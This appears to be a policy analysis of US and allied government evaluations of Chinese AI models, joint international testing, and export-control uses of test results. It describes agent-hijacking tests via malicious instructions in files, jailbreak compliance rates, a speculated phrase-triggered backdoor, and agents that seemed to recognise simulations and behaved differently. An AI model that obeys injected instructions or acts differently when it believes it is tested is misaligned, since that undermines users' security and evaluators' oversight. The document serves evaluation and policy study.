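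Hartford is right that the report contains no evidence of a backdoor or of spying through the weights. NIST does not claim in its statement to have found either, though a reader who saw "adversary", "security" and "risk" together might well assume that it had. But he goes too far in concluding that there is nothing to find. A model with a backdoor could behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input, and tests of hijacking and jailbreaking would probably miss this.

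Hartford's main complaint is that the report blurs the difference between DeepSeek's service and its weights. Using the service sends data to China, but running the weights locally does not, and he invites readers to confirm this by monitoring their own network traffic. This is a fair point about privacy, but it does not rebut the hijacking results. An agent that can send email can be tricked into emailing a password to a criminal, even if the model runs on the user's own computer.

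Hartford also says, wrongly, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models; one of the four American models was gpt-oss, which is open. But CAISI did leave out Meta's Llama and the models of the French company Mistral, so its evaluation can't show whether weak safeguards are typical of open-weight models or peculiar to DeepSeek. Separate results for gpt-oss would help more than an average of the American models, and would test Hartford's view that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak.

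He objects to the private benchmarks because nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the results. Developers could train on the questions if CAISI published them, but it could publish a benchmark after retiring it so that outsiders could check the old results.

Other critics wanted more testing of Chinese models. The Just Security essay calls the American government's work slow and sporadic, and CNAS wants assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. These views are not independent, because the essay's author had recently written a report for CNAS on the same subject. Three days is enough for automated question sets but probably too short for a careful test of hijacking, in which testers have to look for attacks that work on the particular model.

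### Three later reports

By July 2026, CAISI had published three more reports of its own on Chinese models. Together with the September 2025 report and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, these are the five reports that Just Security counts.

| Report | Capability | Cost | Hijacking and harmful requests | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | GPT-5 mini 35% cheaper on average | R1-0528 12 times as likely to be hijacked; 94% compliance when jailbroken | Four times as many as American models |
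| December 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on V3.1 | No result | No result | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | No result | No result |
| July 2026: GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 | No result | No successful hijack by public attacks; no refusals on exploit tasks | No result |

The gaps in the table make it hard to follow any property over time, and the test often changed even when two reports covered the same property. Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, agreed with 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese. V3.1 had scored 12% in September, but CAISI had since expanded the questions and warned against comparing the scores directly. It retested some older models on the new questions and found that K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, but relatively uncensored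 in English, Spanish and Arabic. These results do not fit Just Security's claim that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more aligned with the party, in English as well as in Chinese.

The cost result for DeepSeek reversed in CAISI's May 2026 report on V4 Pro. Before comparing costs, CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or charged much more per token (a word or piece of a word), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

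The range is wide partly because V4 Pro costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for new input but less for cached input and output. A million tokens of new input cost $1.74 with V4 Pro and $0.75 with GPT-5.4 mini. For cached input, which the service has recently processed and stored, the prices are about $0.015 for V4 Pro and $0.075 for GPT-5.4 mini. Output costs $3.48 with V4 Pro and $4.50 with GPT-5.4 mini. For example, if both models read a million new tokens once and write 50,000, V4 Pro costs about $1.91 and GPT-5.4 mini about $0.98. But if an agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads cached input totaling five million tokens, and writes 100,000, V4 Pro costs about $0.59 and GPT-5.4 mini $0.90. The choice of tasks can therefore determine which model is cheaper. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out what customers spend on failed attempts.

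The V4 Pro report is good evidence that CAISI does not simply produce whatever suits American companies, because CAISI published a finding on cost that helps DeepSeek's sales.

### GLM-5.2: more disclosure and a mixed verdict

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) addresses several of Hartford's complaints, though it does not mention him. It explains that the testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers, and that results from Z.ai's service might differ.

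They also explain which safeguards were on. They ran the capability tests on versions of the American models with the developers' outside filters switched off but the models' trained refusals still active. They ran the security and safeguards tests on the public versions, filters included. GLM-5.2 had no outside filters in either case. The safeguards comparison is therefore still between a model without outside filters and products that have them, but readers can now allow for the difference. A company that runs GLM-5.2 could add a filter, as Hartford recommends.

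In a new hijacking test, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks against each model, picked the best one for each situation, and then used it in fresh scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, the model resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second result is weaker evidence because it covers only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

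CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software without any stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored the detail of those answers but not their accuracy, so the test does not show that they would help anyone make a weapon.

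These results make the September 2025 figures a poor guide to Chinese models in general. Just Security calls Chinese models' safeguards "consistently weak", which is true of GLM-5.2 on exploit tasks and biology but not of its resistance to hijacking.

CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, more than a month after officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing. The halt therefore did not cover all of its solo reports, which makes an exemption for Chinese models more plausible. The halt also can't fully explain why the assessment lacks tests of party narratives, since the V4 Pro report had already left them out in May.

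The full document is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of publication. Updating a company's value is harmless, but readers cannot tell what else changed after the testers had finished.

### How to turn test scores into months

An official may not know how to interpret a score of 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. "Eight months behind" is much easier to understand, but CAISI needs several steps and some debatable assumptions to reach that estimate.

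The method is adapted from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. A model's chance of success on a task is p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

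CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The testers plot these abilities against release dates and draw one line through the American models that set a national record and another through the Chinese models that did the same. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which shows how long ago American models first reached the ability that Chinese models have now. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the lines were also roughly eight months apart.

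Describing a model's ability with a single number requires deciding how much each field counts. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, so its figure for V4 Pro's overall lag averages very different gaps. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, with 97% against 100% on one set of problems, but scored 32% against 71% on difficult cyber challenges. A buyer who only wanted help with mathematics could reasonably consider V4 Pro almost up to date.

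The choice of benchmarks matters even more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust, since it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. Still, changing the benchmarks moved the estimate by six months, far more than the statistical error CAISI reports for V4 Pro's score (28 points, or about two weeks of progress at the recent American pace).

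The July report on GLM-5.2 changed the mixture of tests again. CAISI dropped abstract reasoning as a field and fitted a separate scale for cyber skills. It gave no lag in months, but named the American models that GLM-5.2 resembled. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6, its nearest match in cyber skills, about four months before. The change from eight months in May to six in July may come partly from the new mixture of tests, so it does not show that China gained two months on America.

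### Why published estimates disagree

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The estimate covers only cyber tasks. It is the right figure for someone defending a bank, who needs to know when criminals will be able to download capabilities that companies now keep behind filters. CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 is at the lower end of that range, so the two institutes broadly agree.

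CAISI's figure of eight months is how far the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones in general ability. An official who wants to know whether export controls are slowing China down would look at this figure, but could not tell from the lag alone what caused it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag in general capability at four months in May 2026, half of CAISI's figure from the same month. Epoch AI uses its own collection of benchmarks, so the difference doesn't imply that either organisation made a mistake. V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks can affect the estimate.

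Estimates of how far China's best model trails also grow when an American company releases a much better model, even though the Chinese model is no worse than before. They also depend on whether the tester includes American models with restricted access. In CAISI's table for GLM-5.2, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 57% on a benchmark of software exploits, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

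A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's level of 800 points, the American frontier gained roughly 460 points in about eight months. If American progress then became twice as fast, a Chinese model 460 points behind would be only four months behind. UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has fallen since 2025. Chinese developers may have been catching up, but faster American progress could explain some or all of the drop.

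## Organising joint tests with allied institutes

When two institutes publish different figures for the same kind of model, outsiders often can't tell whether the institutes measured different things or one of them made a mistake. A joint test, which two or more institutes design, run or sign together, can sometimes show which is the case. It can also make a result look more certain than it is if the second institute did little more than sign.

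### Three ways to share the work

In a parallel run, the institutes choose a model, agree on a set of tasks and settings, and each run the whole test separately. They compare scores before writing a conclusion. If the scores differ, they go through the logs (the records of what the model did on each task) until they find the reason. A parallel run is the best check on mistakes, but the institutes pay for the same test twice.

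Institutes can instead divide the tasks by expertise. One prepares the Korean questions because it has Korean speakers, another runs the cyber tasks, and a lead institute combines the results. Together they cover more than any could alone, but each part may have been done only once, by one institute.

In the third arrangement, the institutes publish a shared report on one model. They agree on the questions, run their own tests, exchange drafts and sign the report together. UK AISI and CAISI did this for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The institutes may have replicated many of each other's tests or none, so readers need to know which institute ran which test.

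### The British and American tests of 2024

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024 under which their new institutes would share research and test models together. In July 2026, Transformer described the memorandum as still in place.

The institutes tested two models before release that year, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST lists both tests as joint pre-deployment evaluations. Both required the developers' consent.

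For these shared reports, the institutes tested the same broad fields, such as cyber and biology, but largely with their own tasks. Agreement between their results was therefore reassuring, but it was not strict replication. The testing was "pre-deployment", but the public reports came out in November and December, after the companies had released the models, so customers could not read the results beforehand.

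### The International Network and its exercises

The US Departments of Commerce and State convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Network has run three joint exercises. The AI Security Institute dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part.

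The third exercise tested AI agents. The Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States, which founded the Network, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on cyber-attacks. The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about how safe the particular models were. They identified the models only by letters, which avoided embarrassing a developer over an experimental test but also means that outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

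### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

Singapore's part divided the work by language. The organisers took 156 tasks in English, most from public datasets, and Kenya wrote some new ones about fraud. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by being careless. For example, the user might ask it to post tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password.

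The institutes then translated the tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most started with machine translation, which native speakers corrected. They also had to translate parts of the agents' simulated tools, which was harder. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent would search for somebody who did not exist. Errors like this caused some of the failures in the results.

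Singapore ran all the tests with Moonshot, its testing software, and sent the records and a grading guide to the other institutes. Each institute graded the records in one to three languages. Two AI models also graded every task, so that the participants could compare AI and human grades. In the previous exercise, the human graders had the AI grades in front of them and could have copied them. This time the organisers put the AI grades on a separate sheet, which graders could still consult.

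Model A, a large closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between 14% and 35%. Safeguards held up slightly better in English overall, but not consistently, and only because of Model A.

Model A's results vary too much across the nine languages to be explained by chance alone. With 156 tasks and a single run, sampling error would put the best and worst languages about 12 percentage points apart if the model were equally safe in all of them. The actual gap was 24 points. This does not prove that language caused the gap, because different people translated and graded most of the languages. A strict grader in one institute and a lenient one in another would produce the same pattern. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English grades, which reduces this problem for English. To separate the two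 explanations, the institutes would need several graders from different countries for each of the other languages too.

The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. On the careless-handling tasks, an agent that could not work its tools failed just like one that leaked a password. On the malicious-instruction tasks, an agent sometimes passed because it failed to recognise the instruction as a command and copied it as text. Incompetence could therefore make an agent look dangerous on one kind of task and safe on the other. This was not a minor problem, because about 30% of benign tasks in English failed in execution.

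Some agents also seemed to know they were in a simulation. Graders noticed this at least twice with Model A in English and five times with Model B. One agent made up an identity for an official application and advised using "such simulations responsibly". It might have refused if it had thought the application was real.

### How well AI models grade

Institutes use AI models as graders because human graders are slow and expensive. Seah and colleagues compared two AI graders with human graders. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

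The AI graders tended to be more lenient than the humans, so these disagreements mostly did not cancel out in the overall pass rate. In one task the user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as benign. They also sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, whereas humans counted this as partial compliance. In Mandarin, however, both AI graders were stricter than the humans.

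If one institute grades by hand and its partner grades with an AI model, they could report quite different pass rates for identical behaviour. An official reading the two reports might wrongly conclude that the tested models behaved differently.

The human graders were not perfectly consistent either. They disagreed, for example, about whether it was acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. In such cases, some graders gave a verdict anyway and others marked the task as impossible to judge. The institutes dealt with disagreements mainly by discussing them, and concluded that they should have agreed how to judge the doubtful tasks before the test. That is good advice, because people who already know the results may prefer the definition that suits them.

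### Settings in the cyber tests

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber part, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The three testers first ran the same baseline test on two open-weight models to confirm that their set-ups matched. They then divided the work, with each changing different settings.

They used two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. The models had ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The table shows how much the results changed in both parts of the exercise.

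| What changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Language of the task | Model A passed 33–57% of safety tasks, Model B 14–35% |
| AI grader instead of a human | Different verdict on 15–36% of tasks with one grader, 23–41% with the other |
| Set of cyber tasks | The largest effect of anything tested in the cyber part; Cybench was much harder |
| Prompt asking for more reasoning | No significant effect on cyber results |
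| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect on cyber results |
| Temperature, which controls randomness | Model E did worse at high settings; no clear effect on Model F |
| Token limit raised from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no gain for Model E |
| Repeating the same task | On Intercode, mixed success and failure on 49% of tasks for Model E and 57% for Model F |

The last row shows why testing once is not enough. On about half of the Intercode tasks, a model could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed, so two institutes that each ran a task once could get different results by chance. About five attempts per task removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, and ten were little better.

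Prompts and tools may still matter. The two models were weak at Cybench, solving barely 5% of its tasks within the first 150,000 tokens, and no setting will reveal a skill that a model lacks. Model E used up its token allowance on 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, and doubling the allowance did not help. Stronger models may use the extra tokens well. UK AISI has reported elsewhere that larger allowances raise success rates on cyber tasks.

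The testers also found that the same setting can affect models differently. High temperatures hurt Model E's performance but had no clear effect on Model F's, probably because Model F's other settings prevented it from choosing very unlikely words. A common protocol therefore has to specify all the settings that interact.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). This dropped the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator.

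The members listed eight points of agreement in February 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives them in full. The members agreed that testers should have a clear objective, make their work repeatable in principle, match the settings to the purpose, check the quality of the results, report each test separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can understand, state the uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

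Nobody is likely to object to any of this. The five questions the members had not settled are more revealing, because one is what information testers should share. An institute can support repeatable tests in principle and still withhold everything another institute would need to repeat one. The other four were whether every test should start from a theory of how the harm would happen, what to do first with limited resources, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a complete product rather than just the model inside it.

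Members later wrote papers on three of these questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous datasets and jailbreaks. France's institute advised testers to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete products.

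The Network's first detailed guidance appeared in July 2026, alongside a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It excludes safeguards, agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Officials who want to restrict a model will probably care most about these subjects, so the guidance does little to settle the most likely disputes. The members plan to cover agents next.

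### What to agree before a joint test

Open-weight models are the easiest to test jointly because every partner can download them. The partners still need to check that they are running the model the same way. NAAIMES warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. As a simple precaution, each institute can first run a few tasks and compare its scores with published ones.

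Each partner needs the developer's permission to test a closed model, because a company's agreement with one institute does not automatically cover another. The partners should also ask for the same version of the model, with the same safeguard settings.

The partners next choose a test harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its tools and records what happens. Institutes across the Network use UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. NAAIMES recommends such ready-made software because home-made code contains more mistakes, and it advises testers to keep full logs, including those of any AI grader. The partners should always use the same scoring rules, but they do not always need the same prompt, because one that suits one model may not show what another can do.

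Testers who keep adjusting a prompt on the same questions can end up with one that works only on those questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompt and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a small benchmark such as Cybench, which has 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the result that the institutes publish.

Classified findings are also difficult to share. Only four of the Network's ten members (Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, along with New Zealand, which is outside the Network. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership in October 2026, they agreed to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Such channels help two allies that both have cleared staff, but the whole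 Network can't use them. An institute with a classified finding may have to tell some partners only that it has concerns, without giving them any way to check.

Finally, the partners need a rule for signing the joint report. NAAIMES describes *preregistration*, in which testers approve the experiments and even a draft of the report before they receive the model. In a joint test, this would commit everyone to a definition of failure before they knew whom the result would embarrass. It does not resolve every disagreement, so I think each partner should also be free to publish its own scores and a short dissent if the group can't agree on a conclusion. The 2025 exercise had something similar. France and South Korea ran their own variations on the test, which appear separately in the report and do not affect its main safety findings.

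### Joint testing enters a trade deal

The April 2024 memorandum covered only the institutes. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments included the institutes in the Technology Prosperity Deal, a much larger agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology.

Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, CAISI and UK AISI would work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) presented this as a partnership that the deal "strengthens and refocuses". The same list of aims includes promoting American and British exports of chips, data centres and AI models.

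The United States signed similar agreements with Japan and South Korea in October 2025, and these also name the partner countries' AI safety institutes. Within about six weeks, the United States had made cooperation between testers part of its economic deals with three allies.

The British deal would take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a separate Economic Prosperity Deal, which dealt with tariffs. The British deal was not legally binding and committed neither government to spend money, and either side could leave by giving notice.

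On 15 December officials confirmed that the United States had suspended its technology deal with the UK, as the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* says that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made further trade progress a condition of resuming it. American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, which had nothing to do with testing AI models.

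Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), and were still going on when British technology companies visited Washington in June (techUK, 2026). In August the Trump administration threatened Britain with 100% tariffs over its digital services tax. The British government said it was willing to discuss the tax, a response that *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) describes as a concession. By 27 October the two sides had still not agreed on the tax or on online safety rules, and Kirkwood called the deal's revival partial and its future uncertain.

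The clause on testing was therefore on hold for most of 2026, but joint testing continued. Under its own terms, the deal does not affect existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum remained in effect. CAISI and UK AISI both took part in the Network's work in February, wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, and assessed Kimi K3 together in July, though the suspension may have delayed staff exchanges. A small institute whose cooperation depended entirely on such a deal would be in a worse position, because a dispute about beef or taxes could end that cooperation.

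### Washington restricts British access

Joint testing faced a more direct threat in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, whom The Wall Street Journal linked to the halt on CAISI's publications in June, heads that office. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

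Such a policy is defensible because a model that finds flaws in software is a danger to every government that has not yet fixed its own software. Each additional organisation with access is also another place the model might leak from. But allied testers are among the people most likely to notice a danger the Americans have missed, and delay makes their findings less useful.

The effect varied by company. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. But Henry de Zoete, by then UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

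In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again be able to test leading American models before release. He told Bloomberg he was confident of this, but added that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. The White House could presumably ask the companies to withhold their models again.

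Britain has also been making agreements elsewhere. Its technology secretary said in April 2026 that it would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). A May agreement with Australia covers sharing research findings and possibly exchanging staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The renewed partnership with Canada mentions coordinated evaluations only as something to explore. These partners can help with people, languages and methods, but they cannot provide access to the most capable closed models because American companies make them.

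If Washington restricts access to American models again, allied institutes will still be able to test open-weight Chinese models together, so their published joint results will cover Chinese models more than American ones, as CAISI's own results do.

### What a second signature adds

A second institute can add most by repeating the test. Suppose again that a test gives the right verdict nine times in ten, so an adverse result is nine times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. If a completely independent second test is also adverse, the two results together are 81 times as likely for a dangerous model. If the institutes share tools or questions, and half the time this makes the second verdict copy the first, two adverse results are only about 16 times as likely. If the second institute signs the first result without running a test, the ratio stays at nine.

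Institutes are usually only partly independent of one another. The American government did not take part in the 2025 exercise, but the cyber testers used code for Cybench that CAISI had written. A mistake in that code would have affected both CAISI's results and its partners'. A common harness has this drawback, but it makes scores much easier to compare. A reasonable compromise is to run the main test with common software and then have one partner repeat a sample of the tasks with its own software.

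Working with a partner that another government funds also gives some protection against bias. The US Commerce Secretary cannot cut UK AISI's budget or dismiss its director, and a British minister gains little if an American company beats a Chinese one to a contract. But Britain wants access to American models and relief from American tariffs, so it has reasons not to annoy the US government. A British signature therefore adds the most credibility to a report that criticises an American model, because signing it could put that access or relief at risk. When a report criticises a Chinese model, the two governments' interests align, so readers should rely more on the details of the test.

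How well a joint test protects findings from suppression depends on its terms. If a partner has its own copy of the results and the right to publish them, officials in one country can't suppress a finding alone. But if both governments must approve a joint report, either can block it. Parallel runs protect findings better than a shared report because each institute has its own complete set of results.

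The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out during the halt on CAISI's publications, but so did the assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI produced alone. The events of 2026 therefore do not show that testing jointly with a British institute protects an American report from such a halt.

Shared political aims reduce the value of an ally's signature on joint results most when the test requires political judgment. Two friendly institutes can check each other's count of solved hacking puzzles, but they are less useful as a check on which statements about China count as propaganda, because their shared aims may lead them to classify the statements the same way. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part in the Network to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", among other aims.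 On a political question such as what counts as propaganda, agreement from a country like Singapore, which tries to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, would be stronger evidence than agreement from Britain.

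## How test findings can enter export and trade decisions

American officials can restrict foreign AI through several legal routes, none of which requires findings from an evaluation institute. For example, they can stop a Chinese AI company from buying American technology without seeing any test of its models. On some routes, officials can count a finding among their legal grounds, while on others they cite it only to win support for a measure that legally depends on something else.

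### Entity List decisions

The End-User Review Committee decides which foreign parties go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Neither NIST nor CAISI has a seat, so a test report reaches the committee only if one of the departments brings it.

According to the Federal Register, the committee adds a party by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Four departments vote, so three can list a company, and any one can block its removal. This rule suits test results poorly because they go out of date quickly. If the committee listed a developer over one model's weak safeguards, the developer might fix them in its next model a few months later and still need every department's consent to leave the list.

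The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* gives the legal standard. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party's activities threaten American national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk of this. American courts use similar wording for brief police stops in the street, which require far less than proof of a crime.

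A test finding is admissible under this standard, but it is rarely sufficient on its own. A high score on CAISI's cyber tests, for example, would show only that a developer makes a good model. If the committee also had intelligence that the developer was supplying the model to military hackers, the score would help to show why that mattered.

A model's capabilities matter most under a policy that BIS published in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes how a foreign company that trains a model for a Chinese company can be added to the Entity List if the model "could support" military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Biological or cyber test results would be directly relevant to that decision.

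The published reasons for listing AI companies have concerned their customers and suppliers. In March 2025 the committee said that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had developed large models and advanced chips for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The academy replied that the decision had no factual basis. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, went on the list in January 2025 over its ties to Chinese security services, according to Just Security. CAISI published its assessment of the company's GLM-5.2 model 18 months later.

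The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to warn a company or ask for public comments before listing it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for this exemption. The exemption has a good reason, since a company with advance notice could stock up on chips, but it also means that nobody outside government can challenge a test result before officials act on it. A listed company can ask to be removed, and BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare.

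### Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary

On 23 November 2026 BIS listed seven companies connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had been a major customer of the American chip designer Nvidia. American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. An unnamed person told CNA that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

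The Commerce Department said it blacklisted Apex because of a "significant risk" that the company was involved in smuggling chips or could become involved. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that it is unclear which findings led to the decision. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

Alibaba also develops Qwen, a family of models that American companies use. The allegation concerned where the chips went, so an evaluation institute's findings on the security of Qwen models would neither have provided a defence nor strengthened the case.

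The timing suggests that political pressure played a part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly ten days earlier that Commerce had still not listed Megaspeed, and members of Congress had criticised the department's handling of the case.

Before the Megaspeed decision, BIS had last added companies to the list in October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. In the 13 months between, CAISI published three reports of its own on Chinese models and a fourth with UK AISI, but none led to a listing. Newsquawk's June 2026 headline *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* attributes the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The evidence for this motive is weak because it comes from unnamed sources, but the motive would explain why adverse findings made so little difference.

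### Licences for chips and model weights

A licence rule usually covers a type of product rather than a named company, so it needs a threshold. BIS could base the threshold on test scores, for example by requiring a licence to export any model that solves at least half the tasks on a cyber benchmark. So far it has preferred quantities that a company can calculate without a test.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) January 2025 rule on model weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Exporters needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume approval for Britain, Japan and other close allies, and denial for most other countries. A developer could work out before training finished whether the rule would apply to its model. The drawback is that the threshold measures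 only the computing power used in training, and a small, efficiently trained model could be more dangerous than a large one trained less efficiently.

BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, about a year before Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. BIS formally rescinded the rule in mid-November 2026 and issued a new one. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises the new rule. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres because they could not buy them. The new rule requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, regardless of what the Chinese company's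 models can do.

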